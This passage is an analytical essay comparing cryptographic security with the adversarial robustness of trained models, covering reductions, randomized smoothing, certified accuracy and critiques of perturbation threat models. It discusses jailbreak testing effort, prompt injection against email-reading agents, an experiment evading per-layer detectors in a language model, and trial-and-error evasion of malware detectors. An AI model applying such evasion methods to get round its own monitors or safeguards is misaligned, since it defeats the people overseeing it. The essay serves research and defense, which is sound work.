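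Evans also measured the work an attack takes, using attacks that targeted the model's least likely label. On CIFAR-10, a white-box attack took 82 steps on average, or about $2^{6.4}$. An attack that could only query the model took 60,378 queries, or about $2^{15.9}$. A query isn't the same unit as an AES encryption, but no reasonable conversion would make up a difference of 112 bits.

### The security parameter

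A cipher's designer can make brute force as hard as she likes by increasing a security parameter, usually the key length. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key in AES raises the number of rounds from 10 to 14, so each encryption takes roughly 40% more work, but the search for the key takes $2^{128}$ times as long. Cryptographers build this imbalance into their definitions, which let the user's work grow only polynomially with the security parameter and require the attacker's advantage to be negligible.

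A new attack can remove the advantage that a higher security level gives the defender. Castryck and Decru's attack took only 20 times longer against SIKE's strongest setting than against its weakest.

No known setting of a trained model works like the length of a key, and model size doesn't seem to either. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes image classifiers designed for provable robustness, with up to billions of parameters. When the researchers made the models even larger and trained them with extra data, accuracy on ordinary images kept improving, but the share of images with proven robustness fell. Training against a larger perturbation budget lowers accuracy on ordinary images, whereas a longer key never makes a cipher decrypt incorrectly.

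For language models, a more promising candidate for a security parameter is the amount of computation a model spends on an answer. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) reviews the evidence. Zaremba and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models resisted many kinds of attack better when they reasoned for longer, with exceptions such as when the attacker could distract the model or make it reason less. Another group found that the benefit can reverse if the attacker sees the reasoning, and a third found that it appears mainly in models that training had already made robust. The defender also has to run the extra computation for every answer, and none of these findings suggests that the attacker's work grows exponentially with it.

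### Hours and queries

Language model safeguards have no security parameter, so people who test them often measure effort instead. A developer that pays bounties for jailbreaks, or a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute, can record how many hours experts needed to get past a safeguard, or how many they spent without success. These hours, like a security level, are at least a measure of work.

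The hours that particular testers spend don't give a lower bound on the work an attack needs. If a team succeeds after 40 hours, then 40 hours are enough for people with its skills, but someone else may need only one. If the team fails after 1,000 hours, we have neither a lower bound nor an upper bound. Researchers studied SIDH for eleven years before finding an attack that broke it in about an hour.

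Failed attempts support a weak statistical claim. Suppose 100 testers spend ten hours each and none succeeds. If they are a random sample of some larger group, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of that group would succeed in ten hours, since $0.97^{100}$ is just under 5%. If 10,000 such people try, as many as 300 might succeed. Reporting the test as "1,000 hours" hides this and suggests a depth the test didn't have, because nobody with ten hours can pursue an idea that takes a month to develop. People who enter a bounty program also aren't a random sample of attackers, because they chose to take part for that prize and under those rules.

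Averages are also misleading because attackers of a classifier can look for easy images, whereas a good cipher has no easy keys to find. In Evans's tests, the query attack on CIFAR-10 took 60,378 queries for the average image but 15,795 for the average of the 20 easiest, and it failed on some images after 256,000. With white-box access, the 20 easiest images took an average of 3.6 steps, compared with 82 overall. An attacker who wanted any 20 successes could pick images by a simple greedy rule, which took 1.22 times the minimum possible work, compared with about 20 times for picking at random.

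A jailbreak also takes less effort to use after its discovery. Finding one AES key doesn't help find the next, so an attacker has to repeat the work for every victim. Someone who finds a prompt that works for many requests can publish it, and everyone else can copy it with almost no effort. The hours measure the effort of discovery, which may have little to do with the effort later attackers need.

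Attack effort is more informative as a comparison between safeguards than as an absolute number. If the same team, under the same rules, needed two hours to get past last year's safeguard and 40 to get past this year's, the new safeguard is harder for that team. In cryptographic terms, this 20-fold increase is a little over four bits of security. The comparison is fair only if the team didn't spend the 40 hours on methods that suited the old safeguard. Queries are a somewhat better unit than hours because they don't depend on how quickly someone works, but a better attacker still needs fewer of them.

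### What a reduction proves

Cryptographers can't test every attack either, but for many schemes they offer a reduction, a proof that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that people have long failed to solve efficiently.

Judson and Feigenbaum give the Decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption as an example of such a problem. It concerns a group, which is a set of elements that can be multiplied together, and an element $g$ whose powers produce the whole group. Someone picks secret random exponents $x$, $y$ and $z$. The attacker sees $g^x$, $g^y$ and a third value, which is either $g^{xy}$ or the unrelated $g^z$. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell which it is with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

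ElGamal encryption, a textbook public-key scheme, rests on this assumption. The receiver keeps $x$ secret and publishes $g^x$. To encrypt a message $m$, the sender picks a random $y$ and sends $g^y$ together with $m \cdot g^{xy}$. The receiver computes $g^{xy}$ from $g^y$ and $x$, then divides it out. Now suppose an attacker can tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains, with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$. We can use her to attack the Diffie-Hellman problem:

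1. We receive $g^x$, $g^y$ and a third value $T$, and want to know whether $T = g^{xy}$.
2. We give the attacker $g^x$ as the public key, and she chooses two messages, $m_0$ and $m_1$.
3. We flip a coin to choose $b$ and send her $g^y$ and $m_b \cdot T$.
4. If she guesses $b$ correctly, we answer that $T = g^{xy}$. Otherwise we answer that it is unrelated.

If $T$ is $g^{xy}$, the attacker sees a real ciphertext and guesses correctly with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$. If $T$ is random, then $m_b \cdot T$ is also random and contains no information about $b$, so she is right exactly half the time. We can therefore distinguish the two cases with advantage $\varepsilon$, which must be negligible if the assumption is true.

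This result covers every efficient attacker, including one who uses a method nobody has thought of yet. No amount of testing could establish that, but the result holds only if the assumption is true. Judson and Feigenbaum explain that computer scientists don't have the tools to prove that problems like this are hard, so every practical encryption scheme depends on something people believe but can't prove. AES doesn't even have a reduction of this kind. Confidence in it comes from decades of failed attacks, and proofs about systems that use AES usually start by assuming that it is secure. Evans's statement that cryptography requires proofs therefore applies much more to what people build from ciphers than to the ciphers themselves.

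### Objections to provable security

Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, argued that presenting security results as theorems and proofs often misleads readers about what the results establish. A correct theorem can still establish little about the system people use.

A reduction can be loose, meaning that it guarantees less security for the scheme than the hardness of the underlying problem would suggest. The ElGamal reduction loses nothing, because it turns an advantage of $\varepsilon$ into an advantage of $\varepsilon$. Another reduction might have to guess in advance which of $2^{40}$ messages the attacker will target, and succeed only when the guess is right. If the underlying problem takes $2^{128}$ work, the theorem guarantees only about $2^{88}$ for the scheme. A designer can make up for this with longer keys, but if she keeps the short keys and advertises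 the proof anyway, she has proved much less than her readers are likely to think.

Many proofs also replace part of the scheme with an ideal version. In the random-oracle model, the proof treats a hash function as if it returned a truly random value for each new input. No real hash function does this, and Judson and Feigenbaum note that some contrived schemes can be proved secure in this model even though they are insecure. Cryptographers still use the model widely, and whether they accept it is partly a matter of judgement.

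Someone also has to choose the scheme's parameters. Judson and Feigenbaum describe DUAL_EC_DRBG, a standardized random number generator with a security argument. The people who generated its parameters almost certainly did so maliciously, and many experts believe it contained a back door for the US National Security Agency. Export laws once required keys so short that even a sound scheme gave little protection. A proof can also be wrong, as KINDI's was.

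These objections concern how much a proof supports, but reductions still have one large practical benefit. Many schemes can depend on the same few problems, so analysts can concentrate on those. When someone fails to solve one, every scheme that depends on it gains some credibility. Machine learning has no such shared problem, so when an attack on one adversarial defense fails, we learn very little about other defenses.

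### Randomized smoothing

The closest thing to a security proof for a trained model is a certificate, a proof that no change to a given input within a set budget alters the model's answer. In his talk *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini named certified defenses and adversarial training as the two ideas that had held up.

Randomized smoothing is a popular way to obtain certificates. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved exactly how much protection it gives. The method builds a smoothed classifier from any existing classifier, called the base classifier. To label an image, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, runs the base classifier on the noisy image, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It returns the most common label. The noise masks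 the changes it protects against because it is much larger than they are.

Let $p$ be the probability that the base classifier gives the most common label to a noisy copy of the image, where $p$ is above one half. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.326, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the certified radius is about 1.16. For comparison, an attacker with a budget of 1.0 could change one pixel by all 255 steps, 100 pixels by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by about eight steps each.

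The proof considers the worst base classifier that fits what we know. Suppose the attacker moves the image by $\delta$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and we know only that the base classifier gave the right label to a share $p$ of the original cloud. The shift does the most damage if the classifier's mistakes all lie on the side towards which the cloud moves, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. In that case the right label's share of the moved cloud is

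$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is the radius in the theorem. In the example, at least 63% of the noisy copies still get the right label after a change of size 1.0. The proof assumes nothing about how the base classifier works, so it holds for a neural network of any size. It also doesn't rely on an unproven assumption that some problem is hard to solve, and it holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

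### The failure probability and the radius

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower confidence bound for $p$, with a failure probability of 0.001. Certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the same failure probability with 10,000 copies.

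A failure probability of 0.001 is about $2^{-10}$, far larger than $2^{-128}$. Over 10,000 certified images, as many as ten certificates could be wrong on average. But this is the chance that unlucky sampling misleads the defender, and she can easily reduce it. Suppose the base classifier gives all $n$ noisy copies the same label. With failure probability $\alpha$, the lower bound on $p$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$. For 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, this certifies a radius of $3.81\sigma$. Lowering $\alpha$ to $2^{-128}$ reduces the radius only to $3.13\sigma$. To keep the original radius, the defender needs about 13 times as many copies, which would take just over three minutes for a CIFAR-10 image.

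The number of copies is a true security parameter here. Each additional bit of security adds the same amount of work for the defender and halves the chance of a false certificate. Researchers have little reason to use it, though, because factors other than false certificates limit these defenses.

The limit is the radius, and there the defender pays the exponential cost. Even if every copy gets the same label, 10,000 copies certify $3.2\sigma$, 100,000 certify $3.8\sigma$ and a million certify $4.3\sigma$. Ten times the work adds little more than half a $\sigma$. The alternative is to use more noise, but the base classifier then has to recognize noisier images and makes more mistakes. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius:

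| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

### Certified accuracy today

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within the budget alters the label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports it alongside accuracy under AutoAttack, which can never be lower than certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, so reporting both limits how far it could fall below the AutoAttack figure, while an attack result alone gives no such limit.

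Certified accuracy has risen since 2019 but remains low. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, with 72.3% accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10 it reports 44.3% at a radius of 0.75, but only 12.5% at 2.0 with the larger of two noise levels. These results beat every method in the paper's comparison, but they may not be the best available. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that methods using diffusion models, which can remove noise from an image before classification, still lead on ImageNet, although its own method is 9 to 12 times faster than those methods.

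Some methods avoid sampling by limiting how quickly a model's output can change as its input changes. One of these, *LipNeXt*, beat earlier models in every comparison except CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), where a model from 2022 still led with 49.0%.

A certified accuracy of 44.3% means that an attacker within the budget succeeds on at most 55.7% of the images, or about $2^{-0.8}$ in Evans's terms. Unlike the other machine learning figures in his comparison, this limit is proven, so no later attack can raise it. It is still far higher than a cryptographer would accept.

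Carlini and colleagues identify a further limit of certified models, which they don't consider provably correct in the sense that cryptographic algorithms are. Each certificate covers only a specific input, so a set of certificates proves that no adversarial example lies near the images checked but proves nothing about new images. A reduction for an encryption scheme, by contrast, covers every possible message.

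The defender can get around part of this by certifying each image when it arrives. Distance is the same in both directions, so if the image she receives has a certified radius of 1.16 and the attacker moved it by at most 1.0, the classifier would have given the original the same label. But she doesn't learn whether that label is right, and many images have no certificate of a useful size.

The smoothed classifier abstains when no label is clearly ahead. Using fewer copies makes it faster, but it abstains more often. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images using 100 copies and 1% using 10,000. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain more often by moving images to points where two labels are almost tied, even within the certified radius.

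### Robustness that depends on hard problems

A certificate excludes every damaging change within the budget, including changes that would take too long for anyone to find. Encryption doesn't meet that standard when the key is much shorter than the messages, because an attacker with unlimited computing power can then break any scheme. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether a classifier could likewise be safe if damaging changes exist but are too hard to find.

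They construct a task for which the answer is yes. They start with any classification task that has an accurate but vulnerable classifier, where the perturbation budget limits how many input positions the attacker may change. They then modify the task so that whoever generates an input $x$ also creates a fresh key pair, signs $x$ with the private key, and attaches the digital signature and the public key. The new classifier checks the signature first. If it is valid, the classifier labels $x$ as before, and otherwise it reports tampering.

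An attacker who changes $x$ now needs a valid signature for the changed version, which she can't forge efficiently. Replacing the public key with her own would require changing more positions than the budget allows, because the designers store the key in an error-correcting code. Changing only the signature achieves nothing, because the correct label stays the same. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge a signature by trying every possible one, and then she does about as well as she did against the original classifier.

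The theorem assumes that secure signature schemes with very short signatures exist, so that a forged signature fits within the attacker's budget. Garg and colleagues also constructed a two-label task in which the classifier must always answer and can't report tampering. An efficient attacker causes almost no errors on this task, while an attacker with unlimited computing power makes the classifier wrong about half the time.

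A converse has also been proved. If a classifier resists efficient attackers better than unlimited ones, on a task whose inputs can be generated efficiently, then it is possible to efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but whose solutions no efficient algorithm can find. This kind of robustness therefore requires computationally hard problems, and no one currently knows how to prove that such problems exist.

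Garg and colleagues accept that their task is artificial, and they leave open whether anything similar is possible for image classification. Their construction gives some reason for doubt, because the signature protects only the file and leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before. A camera that signed its photographs could stop an attacker from editing them later, but it would also sign a photograph of a road sign on which she had put a misleading sticker. Earlier work also found that computational hardness can't help when the parts of an input are statistically independent and the attacker's budget is the number of positions she may change, because an efficient attacker can then find adversarial examples with fairly few changes.

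### Attacks that no defender can recognize

Hard problems can help the attacker too. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss give an example based on public-key encryption. Each natural input contains a public key, an unencrypted bit $y$ and an encryption of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a classifier only has to read the unencrypted one. The attacker sends an input whose unencrypted and encrypted bits are chosen independently. The unencrypted bit no longer predicts the label, and every efficient defender is wrong about half the time. None can detect the attack, because checking whether the two bits match would require breaking the encryption.

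*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) drops the perturbation budget and lets the attacker send any inputs, while the defender may raise an alarm. A transferable attack fools every defender limited to a given amount of computation, using inputs that none of them can distinguish from natural ones. An adversarial defense is an accurate model with an alarm, such that every attacker limited to a given amount of computation either causes few errors or sets off the alarm. The paper also considers watermarks, hidden behaviour that a trainer plants in a model to prove ownership. The trainer keeps a set of natural-looking questions that anyone who relies on her model will get wrong, but that someone who trained a model independently could answer.

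The main theorem is that every learnable classification task has at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defense or a transferable attack. It doesn't assume that any problem is computationally hard, only that a circuit of some size $S$ can learn the task. The proof treats watermarking as a contest between one side that plants a watermark and another that tries to remove it. Each side chooses from finitely many circuits, so each has an optimal random strategy, which a mixture of a few circuits can approximate. These strategies yield one of the three, depending on which side does better.

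These defenses differ from ciphers in how much computation the defender needs relative to the attacker. A defense of size about $S$ works against attackers smaller than about $\sqrt{S}$. Głuch and colleagues draw from this the rule of thumb that a defender should allow about $T^2$ steps to withstand an attacker who takes $T$. Against an attacker who takes $2^{40}$ steps, the defender would need about $2^{80}$. By contrast, an AES user who does a trivial amount of work is safe from an attacker who takes $2^{80}$ steps.

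Some tasks favor the defender. If the correct labels follow a rule from a family with bounded VC dimension, a standard measure of the family's flexibility, then a polynomial-time defense works even against attackers with unlimited computation. Transferable attacks require more complicated tasks. Głuch and colleagues constructed a task with such an attack by assuming fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. They also showed that any task with a transferable attack provides two clearly different sources of data that efficient algorithms can't tell apart. Such pairs are a basic ingredient of cryptography.

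Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss later proved a version of the theorem without watermarks. When the stronger side has roughly the square of the other's computing power, every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defense. The guarantees are modest. In one version, the attack causes errors on at least 10% of inputs. Otherwise, a defense either limits errors to 25% or raises the alarm at a rate that differs from normal by at least 0.005 percentage points. A defender might need millions of inputs to notice such a difference.

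The proof depends on each input having one correct label, because the defender compares two models and treats disagreement as a sign of error. If a question has many good answers, as most questions to a language model do, two models can disagree and both be right. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss constructed a task of this kind that has neither a transferable attack nor a defense when the advantage in computing power is somewhat less than quadratic.

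The proof uses a task in which a correct answer has to continue a long calculation that nobody can shorten. Half the inputs are encrypted, which hides how far the calculation has got. An attacker can feed a model's answers back to it until it fails, then send the question it failed on in encrypted form. A defender who does additional calculation after receiving the question can still answer it. Under several strong cryptographic assumptions, computation done after the question arrives therefore protects a system in a way that no fixed model of limited size can. This result supports longer reasoning in language models only indirectly, because the successful defender in the proof doesn't use the trained model when it answers. It is still unknown whether every task with many correct answers has an attack or a defense at some larger advantage.

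## Differences between ciphers and trained models

Cryptographers' argument for abandoning a cipher after an impractical attack has five premises: the designers made an exact claim, the attack refuted it, attacks become more efficient, ciphers stay in use for decades, and a sound replacement is easy to adopt. The last premise is the weakest for trained models, because someone who gives up a broken defense often has nothing sound to put in its place. A break can therefore refute a paper without giving anyone a reason to stop using the model.

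### What a break tells the users of a model

A refuted claim is false in either field, and arithmetic is sometimes enough to refute a robustness claim. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) discusses a defense that a leading security conference had accepted. Its designers reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn every image into the same grey square. Whatever label the model gives the square, it is right for only about one digit in ten, so no defense can exceed about 10% accuracy. Carlini also reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% by changing one line of code. The designers revised the defense twice, and he broke each new version with another one-line change.

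Attacks improve in both fields, but future improvements matter less for trained models. Nobody could run the 2005 attack on SHA-1 when it was published, so people using SHA-1 had to guess when someone would be able to. Attacks on classifiers usually work on the day they are published. Future improvements matter mainly for defenses that nobody has broken yet, especially those for language models. In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but he didn't think anyone could do this for a language model defense.

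Models also don't stay in use as long as ciphers. AES has been a standard since 2001, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it quickly. An eavesdropper can store ciphertext until a better attack exists, but an image that fools a retired classifier is useless to an attacker. However, a model in a car may stay there for the life of the car, and anyone who kept images encoded with InstaHide can attack them long after people stop using the scheme.

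Quickly replacing a broken system helps only if the new one is better. When NIST dropped MAGENTA, it had 14 other candidates, and users of SHA-1 could move to SHA-2. Someone who drops a broken image defense can go back to an undefended model, which attackers fool almost every time, or use adversarial training. Carlini (2018) listed adversarial training on CIFAR-10 as a defense his team had been unable to break at all, so users of thermometer encoding had something better to switch to. But a cryptographer still wouldn't call that model sound, because it got more than half the images wrong under attack.

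People may also have good reasons to keep a model that attackers can fool. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors on the assumption that a motivated attacker can get past them. The detectors still catch known malware from unsophisticated attackers and help route suspicious files to the right experts. The owner of such a detector learns little from a new attack on it. AES also stayed in use after the biclique attack, but its users were in no danger because nobody could run the attack. Users of a broken classifier keep it because it is still useful, even though they are exposed from the first day.

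A break gives people who relied on the defense a reason to act. Suppose a company lets an agent read email from strangers because a filter is supposed to stop 99% of prompt injections. If a new attack gets through 90% of the time, the company can no longer justify giving the agent that access. It may not find a better filter, but it can build a system that depends less on the model. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Barath Raghavan, Schneier on Security, January 2026) gives the example of a drive-through restaurant whose agent only takes food orders and passes everything else to a manager.

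Carlini described a similar approach in *The Adversarial Mind*, a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. A program outside the model could stop an agent from typing into any field marked as a password field, regardless of the model's output. He acknowledged that this limits what the agent can do, and that the program would miss password fields that a website builds in an unusual way.

### What a model has to do besides resist attack

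A cipher has to return the original plaintext, and designers guarantee this by building it from reversible steps. They can add more reversible steps for security without putting correct decryption at risk. Carlini said in the interview that machine learning may be harder for this reason. A model has to be useful first and then also robust, whereas a cipher only has to resist attack.

An image classifier is useful if it agrees with people about what natural images show, and nobody has a formal specification of that. In his 2018 keynote, Evans described an adversarial example as a disagreement between the classifier and reality. For malware, reality is what the program does when it runs, so a tester can run the altered program and see whether it still does harm. For images, reality is human perception, which no program computes. The perturbation budget is only a substitute for human perception,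 and one that is too large permits changes like Carlini's grey square.

A defense that costs accuracy is worth using only if attacks are common enough. Suppose an undefended model labels 95% of ordinary images correctly but none of the attacked ones, while a defended model gets 87% and 50%. If a share $p$ of the images comes from attackers, the defended model is right more often when

$$0.87(1-p) + 0.50\,p > 0.95(1-p).$$

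This holds if $p$ is above about 14%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce such a comparison for real models. One defense was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice at any value of $p$. These thresholds are only as reliable as the attack used to estimate them. If a better attack reduced the 50% in the example to 20%, the threshold would rise to 29%.

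A designer can make a cipher much harder to attack by adding a few rounds. The nearest equivalent for a model is to stack several defenses. Carlini says that an attacker can get past a couple of a block cipher's layers but not all of them, and he thinks enough layers of detectors might have the same effect. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, described an experiment in which an attacker wanted a language model to write database queries without setting off a detector inside the network. With a detector on a single layer, the attacker succeeded and the queries were nearly as good as before. With detectors on every layer, the attacker could still evade them all, but the queries were bad.

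This is encouraging, but adding detectors increases false alarms, a drawback that adding cipher rounds doesn't have. If 20 detectors each raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary inputs, independently, then about 18% of ordinary inputs ($1-0.99^{20}$) will set off at least one detector. Carlini also warns that a fundamentally different attack might bypass every layer at once.

Cipher designers can also prove that a cipher resists particular attacks. AES has no general proof of security, but Carlini points out that its designers could prove that methods such as differential and linear cryptanalysis would never beat brute force against it. Model designers have no comparable proof that a given method will fail on images they haven't seen, because a certificate covers only one image.

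### Which period of cryptography machine learning resembles

In a 2020 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier compared machine learning security with the cryptanalysis of the 1990s, but said the analogy is limited because machine learning is nowhere near as mathematically sound as cryptography. He recalled that attacks came easily in the 1990s too, and that the science settled down once people better understood how attack and defense interact. He expected the same to happen in machine learning. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced attacks on their production systems in the previous three years, but he didn't think this would be the norm in future.

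He has since become more pessimistic, at least about language models. In their 2026 essay, he and Raghavan call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" and write that general safeguards are impossible with today's models. They add that nobody knows whether an immune language model is possible, so "unsolvable" probably refers to current designs. The field may still settle, but in their view that would require fundamental advances in AI, not just more experience with attacks.

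In his 2019 talk, Carlini considered whether the field was like cryptography in the 1990s and answered "Maybe not." One of his two reasons was the gap in attack success rates. The other seems to concern definitions. His slides show altered versions of an image at the same $\ell_2$ distance from the original, presumably to show that they can still look very different to a person. He concluded that the field was like cryptography before Shannon, who gave secrecy a mathematical definition.

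Carlini's comparison is too harsh on the narrow problem of small changes to an image, where robustness within a budget has an exact definition and researchers can prove it for individual images. The comparison fits the wider problem better, because nobody has an equally good definition of what a real attacker may do, though researchers have been working on one. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know, credits Gilmer and colleagues as among the first to treat adversarial examples as a security game, and offers an updated version.

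In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini said that cryptographers had arrived at AES, which he called "basically perfect", in less than six years. After more than six years, machine learning researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. The contrast depends on when we start counting. In the 2025 interview, he said that designers had spent 20 years repairing ciphers after each new attack before they ended up with AES, and he also mentioned 30 years of breaking ciphers. By either count, a decade without a good defense isn't unusually slow. Carlini also acknowledged progress in the 2022 slides, including reliable ways to test defenses and certified robustness on ImageNet, which surprised him most.

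A better reason for pessimism is that progress on image defenses has slowed. In his 2024 talk, Carlini showed how the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack had changed over time. When AutoAttack appeared in 2020, the record had been rising at a roughly steady rate that would have brought it to about 90% by 2024. Instead it levelled off, although researchers had written some 9,000 papers on the subject. He suggested that researchers might have chosen too hard a problem, since they let the attacker know the whole model and change any pixel.

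In the interview, Carlini's median prediction was that models would stay about as vulnerable as they were. He had some hope that new ideas, perhaps in models that reason, would make them robust within a few years. He cautioned that comparing any two fields is risky because they probably have more differences than similarities.

### Whether anyone needs small perturbations

All these comparisons assume that it is worth defending a model against small changes to an image. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that attackers could defeat only with changes people wouldn't notice, and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or add a border to evade detection, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can make an image from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works against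 every model and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

An attacker may not have to alter any images. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, she submits ordinary images and hopes the model gets one wrong. They cite eleven papers whose defenses lowered accuracy on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. With the accuracies in the example above, she would need 20 images on average to find an error in the undefended model, but only about eight for the defended one.

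Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on the paper about how to count errors. He argued that security also depends on how easily attackers can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. A rare kind of error can be worse than a common one if attackers can produce it whenever they like.

Evans listed three problems with the small-perturbation definition in 2018:

- Every model that separates classes has adversarial examples, because some inputs lie right next to a boundary between them.
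- The limit on the attacker's strength is very unnatural.
- The definition values all adversarial examples equally, although misreading a stop sign is much worse than confusing two breeds of dog.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked at what attackers do in practice. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company gave them data on about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its detector had been unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks known for decades. They also studied a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-place teams needed 320 and 608 queries and relied only on their knowledge of the subject.

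Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and the phishing data cover only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A successful gradient attack could well have caused the detector to classify a page as harmless with high confidence, which would have kept the page out of the sample.

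Schneier says that ciphers academics call broken are often still usable, because attackers find it much easier to break into the computer than to do the mathematics. Similarly, someone who hacks an image recognition system can swap the labels "gun" and "turtle" without calculating any perturbation. He expects most attacks on machine learning systems to exploit ordinary software.

But he also gives reasons to worry about attacks on the model itself. An attacker who sends a crafted input is using the system as intended, which is safer for her than hacking it, and she may be able to reach more targets. This is especially true of language model agents. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes prompt injection as the initial access step of a longer attack, like the first stage of ordinary malware. The attacker gets into the rest of the system through the model, so she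 doesn't need to bypass it.

### Whether failure on the simple problem carries over

Carlini and colleagues accept that a model can resist small changes and still fail against real attackers. But they argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. If they are right, researchers can't defend against realistic attacks without also solving the simpler problem of small changes.

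The reply works when the real attacker can do everything the simple attacker can. Suppose someone wants to get a prohibited photograph past a filter. She may change the file in any way that leaves the content recognizable, which includes every change within a small budget. She doesn't have the filter's weights to help her find a small change that fools it, but the results of Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a substitute model is often enough when the target has no defense.

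Network intrusion detection is a possible counterexample. A detector might examine a connection's packet count, total bytes and average packet size. A gradient attack may call for changing only the average, which is impossible in real traffic because the other two determine it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites such constraints as one reason gradient attacks aren't practical in this field. Outsiders also don't have the detector's weights, and its operators don't intend them to query it. A detector can therefore fail a gradient test and still stop the attackers it faces.

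Carlini and colleagues partly anticipate this. They warn that researchers often assume, without saying so, that the attacker can change a model's input features directly, an assumption that may not hold for malware or text.

Attackers who don't compute gradients can still exploit weaknesses that a gradient attack would reveal. Evans's group evaded detectors of malicious PDF files by trial and error. Their program randomly deleted, inserted or replaced parts of a file, opened each variant in a virtual machine to check that it still did harm, and continued with the most promising ones. A single insertion was enough for 162 of the 500 files. Later work needed only the detector's verdict, not a score. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also considers an attacker who, instead of using gradients, makes random changes and keeps the best. The lack of gradient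 attacks in incident reports is therefore weak evidence that models are safe.

The reply also doesn't support a defense that passes the simple test. Nobody had yet broken the Madry defense for handwritten digits within its own rules when Gilmer and colleagues tested it under different rules. When they changed only the background, by any amount, and left the digit clearly readable, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image in a random direction also caused a mistake, after a median of six attempts.

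The reply also doesn't help us choose between two models. In the accuracy example, the undefended model fails completely against small changes, but it does better than the defended model against an attacker who submits ordinary images.

Cryptographers assume an attacker who is at least as strong as the real one in every respect, such as one who can choose the plaintexts. The attacker in a white-box image test knows more than most real attackers but is allowed a narrower range of changes to the image. A defense that withstands the test may therefore still fail against someone who knows less but makes a larger change, and an attack that succeeds in the test may require access that a real attacker lacks.

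Carlini has come to agree partly with the critics. In his 2022 slides, he asked, "Who even is the adversary here?" and called for more attacks and defenses on practical systems. In his 2024 post, he wrote that the field was in a kind of "mid-life crisis", because researchers still hadn't solved the original toy problems, and solving them would no longer be enough.

The objection about realism applies only to research that aims at security. Carlini and colleagues say robustness is also worth studying to estimate how badly a model can behave in the worst case and to measure how far it is from human abilities. In his 2024 talk, Carlini agreed that nobody will disguise a cat as guacamole, a well-known example of such an attack, but he argued that if a determined attacker can't make a model fail, chance won't either. On this argument the attacker doesn't need to exist, because she is only a way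 to search for failures. The search still has to cover the accidents that matter, though, and any small perturbation budget excludes a stop sign that has blown over.
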